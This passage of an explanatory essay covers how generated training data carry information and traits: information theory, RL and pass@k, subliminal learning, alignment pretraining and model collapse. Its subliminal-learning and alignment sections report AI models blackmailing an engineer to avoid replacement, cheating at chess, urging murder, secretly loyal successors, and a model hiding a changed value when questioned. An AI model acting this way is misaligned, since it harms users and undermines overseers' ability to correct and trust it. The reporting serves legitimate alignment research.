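If all three hold, a model trained on generated text learns at most what the human text contained. A corpus with almost no human-written words would then still hold only human knowledge, and counting those words would make models seem less dependent on people than they are.

### What the data-processing inequality bounds

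The third premise is a theorem. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the average number of bits that knowing Y saves in describing X. Let W be the state of the world, H the human text, G the trained generator and T the text it generates. They form a chain, W → H → G → T, if each one depends on the earlier ones only through its immediate predecessor. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(W; T) ≤ I(W; G) ≤ I(W; H).

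The proof is short. There are two ways to split up what H and G together reveal about W:

I(W; H) + I(W; G | H) = I(W; G) + I(W; H | G).

The second term on the left is zero because, once we know the human text, the generator gives us no further information about the world. So I(W; G) equals I(W; H) minus a term that can't be negative. The same steps apply to the next link and to a student trained on T.

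Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and a reporter gets it wrong 10% of the time. The report carries 0.53 bits of information about whether the bridge is open. If training a generator on the report independently reverses it 10% of the time, the generator's version is wrong 18% of the time and carries 0.32 bits. The generator can write a thousand different articles about the bridge, but a student model trained on all of them still gets at most 0.32 bits. The articles differ because of random sampling, which adds no information about the bridge.

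However, the inequality is weaker than it may look, because H is all the human text the generator draws on, which can be far more than the page in the prompt or the student's own corpus. For example, when a model rewrote the sentence about bees, it added the angle of the dance, a detail that was missing from the page but already present in other human writing.

The bound also applies to human text as a whole, not to any one writer. If three reporters are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. A generator that learned to follow the majority would be more reliable than any person it learned from.

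The inequality supports the claim that generated text contains no more about the world than human text did, but it doesn't show whether human style, values or habits of reasoning survive. It doesn't require generated text to resemble human text at all, since even a page of random letters satisfies it.

### Inputs from outside the chain

The second premise fails whenever something else affects what the generator writes or which of its outputs developers keep. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, add a term for such a signal. If S is the signal, the bound becomes

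I(W; T) ≤ I(W; H) + I(W; S | H),

where the last term is whatever S reveals about the world beyond the human text. In the bridge example, a traffic camera that is never wrong would supply the missing 0.47 bits.

Signals differ in where their information comes from. A search tool might return yesterday's newspaper, which is new to the generator but only adds more human text. A thermometer reading or a live server's reply can contain something nobody has written down. A person who lives by the bridge and rejects the inaccurate articles also adds information, which comes from a human but perhaps not from any human text.

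When a model is trained on its own output, the signal used to judge that output has to come from outside the training loop. Li and colleagues describe a model that judged answers by criteria it inferred itself. They repeatedly retrained it on its own judgments. The answers stayed the same, but the model accepted fewer in every round and eventually rejected nearly all of them.

The proof checker Lean follows public rules, so anyone who had them could, with unlimited time, work out every verdict it will ever give. If the human text includes those rules, the verdicts strictly add no information, and the extra term is zero. Li and colleagues still count proof checkers among the signals that add information, and in practice models do improve when trained on proofs that checkers accept. The paper also cites FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, which combine a language model with automatic evaluation, for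 algorithms with better guarantees than the best that people had designed. No human text contained those algorithms, even if existing mathematics implied them.

### Information for a learner with limited computation

The inequality doesn't account for computation. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so in Shannon's sense, learning the factors adds no information to the number. The same is true of a 600-digit product of two large primes, but finding the factors takes vastly more work than multiplying them. A generator that chose the primes and wrote them beside their product would give a student model something it could hardly have worked out from the product alone. Similarly, the axioms already imply a theorem, but that is little help to someone who can't find the proof.

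*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) made a related point about BERT, an early language model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. Those numbers contain no more information about any task than the sentence did, but other programs can use them much more easily. The paper measures information relative to a particular learner. By that measure, processing can add information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold.

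Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and separate what a limited learner can learn from what merely looks random to it. Take all the programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset X within a given time limit. Writing down program P takes |P| bits, and encoding the data with its help takes another log₂(1/P(X)) bits. The best program, P\*, minimizes the expected total,

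|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The length of P\* is the dataset's epiplexity, and the second term is its time-bounded entropy. A million coin flips have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best program for predicting them is very short and assigns every sequence the same probability. The string 010101 repeated endlessly has little of either. A library of novels has a lot of epiplexity, because a program that predicts novels well has to encode grammar, geography and some information about how people behave.

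A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss on each new token during training and its final loss. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 2 over a million tokens, the area is one million bits. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the area is zero. A stricter method trains a student model on samples from a teacher model. It usually gives estimates several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank datasets similarly.

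Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation alone can create learnable structure. Each automaton was a row of cells, each on or off, with a fixed rule that set a cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers started from random rows of 64 cells, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

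| Rule | What happened in training | Entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model learned the periodic pattern almost at once | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | The loss kept falling slowly | Medium | High |

All three rules are equally short, so the extra structure under rule 54 came from running it. Rule 30 required just as much computation but produced nothing the model could learn. A developer who spends more computation on generating text therefore may not get more useful text.

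The structure also depends on the learner. In another experiment with rule 54, one model could write out intermediate rows before the final one. Above a certain amount of compute, it did better than a model that predicted the final row directly, probably because it had learned the simple rule. The measured epiplexity then dropped abruptly. Only a learner without enough compute to run the rule has to learn about the moving patterns it creates and what happens when they collide.

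A model can even learn skills that nobody used to produce the text. Finzi and colleagues borrow an example from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. The author of a murder mystery may choose the culprit first and then plant the clues, but a model that predicts the culprit's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues found a simple version of this with sequences that a program drew from a table of probabilities. When they hid part of the table from the models, the models learned to estimate the missing part from the sequence itself, which the program never did.

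Rearranging text can have a similar effect. When the researchers put the final board position before the moves in records of human chess games, epiplexity rose, even though the games were the same. A model trained on this version was better at judging which side was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles. This may help explain how rewritten web pages can improve a model without adding facts.

Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner extracts, not whether the structure is useful, so a higher value does not guarantee better performance on a given task. The paper proves only that some datasets have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of their size, which is very slow. The evidence for larger amounts comes from experiments.

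### AlphaZero as the limiting case

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it had no human games to compress. The rules of chess and the training program are both short. In Shannon's sense, they contained all the information about chess from the start, because the random draws in training add none. Yet the trained network stores megabytes of structure, covering openings, tactics and the value of pieces in different positions, and plays better than any person. Finzi and colleagues argue that this knowledge came from computation, and that it makes little sense to say AlphaZero learned almost nothing.

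AlphaZero's play is not a compressed copy of the rulebook just because people invented chess, any more than a book on chess strategy is.

AlphaZero shows that a system can learn a great deal without human examples, but it doesn't show that language models do. Language models already have most of their abilities when reinforcement learning begins, so the question is how much the training adds.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

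Researchers usually approach this with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and the score for a test is the average over its problems. The hypothetical example below has two problems.

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per attempt | 50% | 90% |
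| Problem B, chance per attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 25.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

RL has made this model much better at answering on the first try, but it can now solve only one of the two problems, however often it tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with images. The RL-trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

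Lucky guesses could explain some of the correct answers that base models reached only after many attempts, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that a base model rarely got right, at least one of its solutions used valid reasoning. In a check of only two problems, the base model also gave fairly high probability to the solutions that its RL-trained version wrote. The researchers conclude that RL finds reasoning paths the base model could already produce.

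Distillation, by contrast, made a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model better than its base model at every number of attempts when it was trained on R1's traces. The traces evidently contained something new to the smaller model, though not necessarily new to humanity, because R1's own base model had learned from a huge corpus.

Whether a solution counts as "already there" in a model depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. But a model with a 1-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem has a 77% chance of failing 256 attempts in a row. No finite sample can distinguish a tiny probability from zero, so Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, asks whether a model can reach a solution in a realistic number of attempts.

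#### Longer training and lost problems

One reply was that the RL runs had been too short. ProRL (2025) trained models for longer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), those models kept learning to solve new problems on some difficult coding tasks and some unfamiliar kinds of task, but levelled off on others. *BroRL* (2025) increases the number of attempts per problem instead of the number of training steps.

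*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary RL made some problems solvable that a 7-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts. An average can hide these gains, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems, and the losses grew with further training. On two hard tests, going from 5 to 20 passes over the training problems raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

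Their explanation follows from the formula. If one of eight attempts succeeds, p is probably near 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More practice on that problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it can make the model's solutions less varied. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Olmo 3's method discards groups of attempts that all fail. Chen and colleagues instead made each failed attempt less probable, which leaves more probability for approaches the model hasn't tried.

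The gains from the full method were uneven. Pass@256 on AIME 2025 rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, which is only three more problems out of 30. On the two larger hard tests, the method only matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points. So RL can let a model solve new problems, but these results are not yet strong evidence that it adds many.

Later results are mixed on whether RL widens the range of problems a model can solve or mostly makes it more reliable. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) again found that base models match or overtake models trained with standard RL when both get many attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies the problems a model may stop solving after RL as those the base model solves only occasionally. *Ring-Zero* (2026) applied RL directly to a base model with a trillion parameters. The share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) rose early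 in training and then levelled off, while the share solved in a single attempt (pass@1) kept rising. RL may well widen what a model can solve at first and mostly make it more reliable later.

#### New combinations of old skills

Pass@k doesn't distinguish between a missing skill and a missing combination of skills. A model might know how to convert miles to kilometres and how to calculate a speed, but never do one after the other. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) tested models with up to 512 attempts and found that RL built new combinations if the model had the component skills, and otherwise only made existing solutions more likely. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and combine them in patterns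 they hadn't practised.

*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition. Its models learned through RL to solve chains of three to five subproblems if they had first seen examples of chains with two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the models could solve each subproblem on its own.

These results may be compatible. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some could perform every component reliably but learned nothing from RL, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the components was enough for them to start learning. So what RL adds depends on whether the base model occasionally succeeds by itself.

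If it never does, help has to come from elsewhere. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a teacher model's solutions to about 20 problems at the edge of their ability before each of three rounds of RL. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The solutions come from outside the student, but the teacher is also a language model, so this doesn't necessarily take either of them beyond human text.

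Even if RL only makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce, it doesn't follow that generated text is only a compressed copy of human text. Suppose a model would write a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts. The proof may add no information, in Shannon's sense, beyond what is already in the model and the rules of logic. But a student model with the same success rate, limited to 100 attempts, would have about a 1% chance of finding the proof, so a verified copy would be very useful to it. *Ring-Zero* asserts that RL can't invent mathematical concepts missing from pretraining, but it reports no experiment that tests this by removing a concept, and AlphaZero gives some reason to doubt it.

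### Which kinds of data are compressed copies

| Generated data | Does the data add facts about the world beyond human text? | Can the data contain work that the student couldn't have done? |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrased pages and textbooks | No | A little, through condensing and combining |
| Unchecked traces from a teacher | Only if the teacher learned from other sources | Yes, but errors come with it |
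| Text written with a search tool | Only if the results include material nobody wrote | Yes, from combining sources |
| Transcripts of agents using live systems | Yes, in the systems' responses | Yes |
| Proofs accepted by a checker | No | Yes |
| Games from self-play | No | Yes |

The claim that generated text is only a compressed copy of human text is most accurate for facts that nobody can deduce, such as the date of a battle or the price of bread in a particular town. If no source gives the date, a model can't learn it by writing more about the battle. Rephrased pages and generated textbooks come closest to being compressed copies, but even they can be more useful than the originals for training a model.

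The claim that generated text is only a compressed copy of human text is technically defensible but misleading for mathematics, code and games. Most of the difficulty in these fields is in working out consequences, and a computer can work out some that no person has written down. Records of experiments and of software running on live systems are a clearer exception, since they can contain facts that weren't in any human text.

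The mathematics in a model's reasoning trace may be new even when the informal phrases around it come from human text. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* learned from rewards for correct answers, with no human-written solutions in that stage of training, and scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME. Its traces still include "brain fart" and "wing it", which the paper attributes to internet forums and other informal human writing in the pretraining data.

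## Which values and habits pass from one model to the next

Slang such as "brain fart" almost certainly came from people, but the origin of most tendencies is harder to tell. Suppose a developer has a model rewrite thousands of forum posts by tenants in a calm tone, then throws out every rewrite that mentions a lawsuit. A student model trained on the results may treat damp walls as a serious problem because the tenants did, and end its answers by offering further help because the first model does. It may also rarely suggest going to court, because the developer removed those rewrites. You couldn't tell from the student's answers alone which of these habits came from the tenants, the first model or the developer.

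A developer can strongly shape training data even when a model writes all of it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 model-written transcripts in which an AI assistant passes up a chance to reach its goal unethically. Misconduct in tests, such as blackmail, fell only from 22% to 15%. The team then generated transcripts using extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, and deleted those instructions before training. With the best instruction, misconduct fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it explained its reasons more often in the second.

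### A preference for owls, passed on in numbers

A generator can also pass on traits that no reader could find in its text. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025, called it "subliminal learning", and published the study in *Nature* in April 2026. The main experiment had five steps:

1. Give GPT-4.1 a system prompt, or standing instruction, to love owls.
2. Ask it to continue sequences of random numbers.
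3. Discard any answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.
4. Train a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls.
5. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The effect also appeared with favourite trees, and with computer code instead of numbers. In the number experiments, the filter removed 23% to 38% of the teacher's answers, and each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

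Harmful traits passed through numbers too. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, one whose behaviour conflicts with its developers' intentions, and also removed numbers with negative associations. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, the student replied, "The best solution is to murder him in his sleep", which Live Science used as the title of its article. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering.

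The transfer mainly worked when teacher and student were the same model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did not give a Qwen model the preference for owls. A proof in the original paper helps explain this. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table of how much each output on the training prompts changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about JΔ. If a student with the same starting parameters takes one small training step to match those outputs (with squared error as the loss), its parameters move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the teacher's change and the student's is

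Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's trait on this step, whatever the prompts are about. If the trait affected the outputs at all, the student moves towards it.

A model with two parameters, u and v, illustrates this. Suppose its preference for owls is u + v, the next number it writes depends only on u, and both parameters start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises both to 0.1, which also slightly changes the numbers it writes. Training a student to match those numbers raises its u to 0.1 but leaves its v at zero, so the student acquires half the teacher's preference for owls. In a different model, the parameter that controls the numbers might not affect the preference for owls, or might even reduce it.

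*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the first step and a small change in the teacher. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested a longer run, using a small network for recognizing handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits, and the student learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognized 55% of real digits, where guessing would give 10%. The overlap between the student's updates and the direction that improves digit recognition was tiny but positive at 78% of the steps. When the researchers removed this overlap from every update, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before.

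### How far the effect reaches

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for subliminal learning in language models. Telling a teacher model to love owls has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. A student trained on numbers the teacher generated learns a similar vector. When the researchers reset the student's activity along that vector to its original level, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. The explanation also predicts which traits transfer. Steering could not make the original model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences passed to a student.

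The owl experiments may be weak evidence about large-scale training. Most of those on open models use LoRA, which freezes the model's parameters and trains a small add-on. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the transfer was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and vanished when all the parameters were trained. The transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the prompt it was trained with and in 12.9% under an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA-style training, but they regard this as part of how it works, not as an artifact. Pretraining changes every parameter, so preferences may not pass this way during pretraining. OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes GPT-4.1 for outside researchers, so we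 can't tell whether the original result depended on LoRA.

Other experiments suggest that more than simple preferences can transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words and then had it answer unrelated questions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at letter counting. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for prompts with men's names. A third teacher cheated at computer chess in every game, and students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, versus 10.9% for the original model.

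The French and chess student models trained on text and, at each position, on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. A developer can get these probabilities from its own models, but someone collecting chatbot conversations from the web can't. The letter-counting student trained only on ordinary text.

A student model may acquire a teacher's trait without training on the teacher's text. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student trained only on its own answers, each scored by a judge model, and still acquired the judge's hidden trait. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference between this judge's scores and another judge's. Olmo 3's developers used Qwen3 32B to score open-ended chat, so traits could also pass this way in ordinary training, whether or not any did in that case.

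Using a different base model does not fully prevent hidden transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites recent work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Most training data resembles those prompts more than it resembles lists of numbers. But shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes the signal hidden in such lists, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Hidden transfer probably matters most inside a company that trains new models on the outputs of older ones with the same base, as OpenAI could have done with the models it reportedly built on GPT-4o.

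### Teaching character with generated documents

The traits in these experiments were hidden, but developers also put values into generated text openly. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether writing about AI affects how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training, and varied only the material about AI. For one model, they removed most discussion of AI, along with negative portrayals of intelligent machines and other non-human characters. They trained two others on the unfiltered text plus an extra 1% of generated documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction, in which an AI behaved either well or badly.

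The test had 4,174 questions with two options each. In one question, an AI designing its successor must choose between giving it the goals in the official specification and making it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before post-training. The generated documents covered the scenarios in the middle column but not those in the right-hand column.

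| Training text | Scenarios in the documents | Scenarios from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| 1% documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| 1% documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training on supervised examples and preference pairs. When a system prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the model trained on good documents chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad documents now did better than the unfiltered one. Training on the good documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 points. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and their post-training included no RL.

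OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) added the missing stage, reinforcement learning (RL). Its researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same documents, then used RL on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, good documents still led to better answers than bad ones, but the difference was smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two kinds mostly gave similar results, and both were at least as good as no documents. When the models worked as agents, the average scores did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help by making AI misbehaviour a more prominent topic for the model, whether the AI in them behaves well or badly. That would also explain why bad documents helped after post-training in the smaller models.

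Anthropic got a more lasting effect than OpenAI. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on generated documents about the company's constitution, which describes the character Claude should have, and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In a test where an AI can blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through RL. Some of the difference is probably because Anthropic's RL tasks rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also describe a named character and its reasons, while OpenAI's are scenarios about various fictional AIs.

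Such documents usually start from a written specification. For *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 divided a specification into topics and built documents from them in six steps. A judge then filtered the results, leaving 25 million tokens for training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, models that received such documents from the first token of pretraining followed their constitution best, especially on hard questions. Tice and colleagues found that adding them in the last 1% to 10% of training gave most of the benefit.

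Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show that the documents a model is trained on can change what it learns from later examples. They trained one copy of a Llama model on documents that attributed a taste in cheese to a preference for affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same taste to a preference for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations that favoured, for instance, cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. In another test, training on both documents and examples reduced unethical actions by a Qwen agent from 68% to 5%, while training on examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced them only to 48%.

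This influence can be fragile. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about fictional shipping dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, even when it costs them money. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit cut this to 13%. In conversation, the changed model described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

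RL can also weaken the documents' effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with RL, the documents' effect on the choices of a model that answered without reasoning first shrank from 34 percentage points to 8. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that generated documents do not protect a model against the broader misalignment that can develop when RL rewards cheating.

### Does a smaller human share make a model less human-like?

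The human-written share of the training data can't explain the largest difference in Tice and colleagues' table. The model trained with good documents chose the misaligned option 9% of the time and the model trained with bad documents chose it 51% of the time, although both trained on the same web text and the same amount of generated text. In the owl experiment, GPT-4.1 wrote all the fine-tuning answers for both the student that preferred owls and the one that didn't. In both cases, the content of the generated data made a large difference while the amount stayed constant.

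This doesn't rule out an effect from a much smaller human share. Testing that would require training models on the same subject matter with, say, 90%, 50% and 10% of it in people's own words, then comparing the models' judgements with people's. None of these experiments did that. They also measured good behaviour, which is not the same as human-like behaviour, since a person facing dismissal might well resort to blackmail.

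Models can learn deceit as well as honesty from human text, which includes many depictions of hostile machines. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. Tice and colleagues found more direct evidence. They got a 14-point improvement by removing discussion of AI from the training data, and most of what they removed was presumably written by people.

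The generated stories that improved Claude's behaviour also drew on human psychology, because the team expected a model's idea of character to rest on it. Many showed an AI setting healthy boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. Replacing human text with generated text therefore doesn't necessarily make a model's values less human, but it may give more weight to the values of the few people who write specifications and prompts, and less to those of the millions who wrote the web.

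In two studies, a generator's quirks mostly did not build up as each model trained on the last one's output. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, tested this over ten generations, training a fresh copy of the same Qwen model each time on numbers generated by its predecessor. The original teachers mentioned owls in every answer about animals. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth, a relative loss of about 10% per generation after the first. The decay may usually be faster, because the team chose two of its three chains for having teachers that produced plenty of usable numbers. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) repeated the cycle with conversations and documents and mostly found that further rounds changed little.

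A quirk that fades from one model to the next can still build up if every generation adds to it. If 90% of it carried over and each new model added one unit, the total would level off at ten units (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …). A stock phrase that every developer's prompts happen to encourage might build up this way, but this is only arithmetic, and no experiment here shows it happening. The loss of variety over generations is a separate problem that could occur even if no particular quirk grew.

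Reinforcement learning (RL) seems a more likely way for models to move away from human habits, because it can strengthen reasoning that no person would write. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild example. Student models trained on such reasoning would learn the same habits even if they never went through RL. But a change in a model's written reasoning needn't change its values, and the two didn't always match in Baines and colleagues' models. After RL, the model trained on charter documents sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the more profitable option anyway.

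## What happens when generated data replace human data

Suppose a researcher measures 100 adults from a population with a mean height of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. She fits a normal distribution to the measurements, discards them and draws 100 made-up heights from the fitted distribution. Then she fits a new distribution to the made-up heights, draws another 100 from that, and keeps repeating these steps without measuring anyone again. After enough rounds, all the heights she draws are nearly the same.

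This is the simplest case of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy when successive models train on their predecessors' output. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) shrinks because 100 samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true mean. With the usual maximum-likelihood fit to n samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by (n − 1)/n. This familiar bias also appears in Turgeman and Tirer's *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026). With 100 samples, the expected variance falls by 1% a round, so after 100 rounds 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of it remains. A few runs with unusually large variance pull up that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%.

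Correcting the 1% bias doesn't solve the problem, because random changes in the variance multiply. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 1.1 × 0.9 = 99% of the variance. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., *Nature*, 2024) proves that the variance goes to zero even with the corrected fit. The mean drifts too, since every fit is slightly off and no new measurements correct it. With the uncorrected fit, the height where the curve finally settles varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the same as the standard deviation of individual people's heights.

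Rare cases disappear first. When 37% of the variance is left, the standard deviation is about 6 cm. Ignoring drift, the share of people more than 10 cm from the mean has fallen from 32% to 10%, and the share more than 30 cm from it has fallen from 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

Subjects and words can disappear all at once. Suppose 1% of documents mention a certain disease and each generation learns from 100 documents. There is a 37% chance that none of the 100 mentions it. A model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its data would then never mention the disease, and neither would any of its successors. A subject that appears in 10% of documents has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of disappearing in the same round. (Real language models give every token some probability, so their losses are less absolute.)

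### Replacing the original data or adding to them

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model. They trained OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, the model generated the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. The next generation of the model trained on that dataset and generated another. The researchers ran one version of the experiment with none of the original articles in later generations' training data, and another with a random 10% of them included in each generation.

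Training on the real articles lowered the first model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Later generations did worse without the original articles, but only slightly worse when their training data included 10% of them. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models generated more text that was highly probable under the first model, along with some that the first model would never have produced.

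The team's use of beam search to generate text probably made this worse. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation instead of sampling at random. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods would overrepresent common text even if the model were perfect.

Developers don't normally delete their old data, though. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing old data with adding to them. They pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each generation of models write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell.

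Part of that advantage could have come from training on more data, so the team also tried replacing the old stories with ever larger sets of generated ones. The models still got worse, but more slowly. A calculation for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, gives the same ranking.

| Training data for generation i | Original share at generation 100 | Squared error at generation 100, compared with the first |
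|---|---|---|
| Newest generated batch only | 0% | 100 times |
| Generated data only, i times as much | 0% | About 5.2 times |
| Original data plus every generated batch | 1% | About 1.6 times |

If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of squared error. If the dataset at generation i is i times as large as the first, that generation adds only 1/i as much, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … still grows without limit. If researchers instead keep all earlier data and add equal-sized batches, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the total. Its random errors shift the fit by 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, even though the original data's share keeps falling towards zero.

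GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in this experiment, so the strict human-written share was zero in every generation. Avoiding collapse therefore depends on keeping the data the models are supposed to match, whether people or models wrote them. Human text matters because it is usually what developers want their models to match.

Models can still get worse when the original data are kept. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test with pictures of faces, error rose slowly, and the models stopped producing details such as glasses. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that for some specially constructed families of models, a single round of generated data can cause collapse even if the original data remain.

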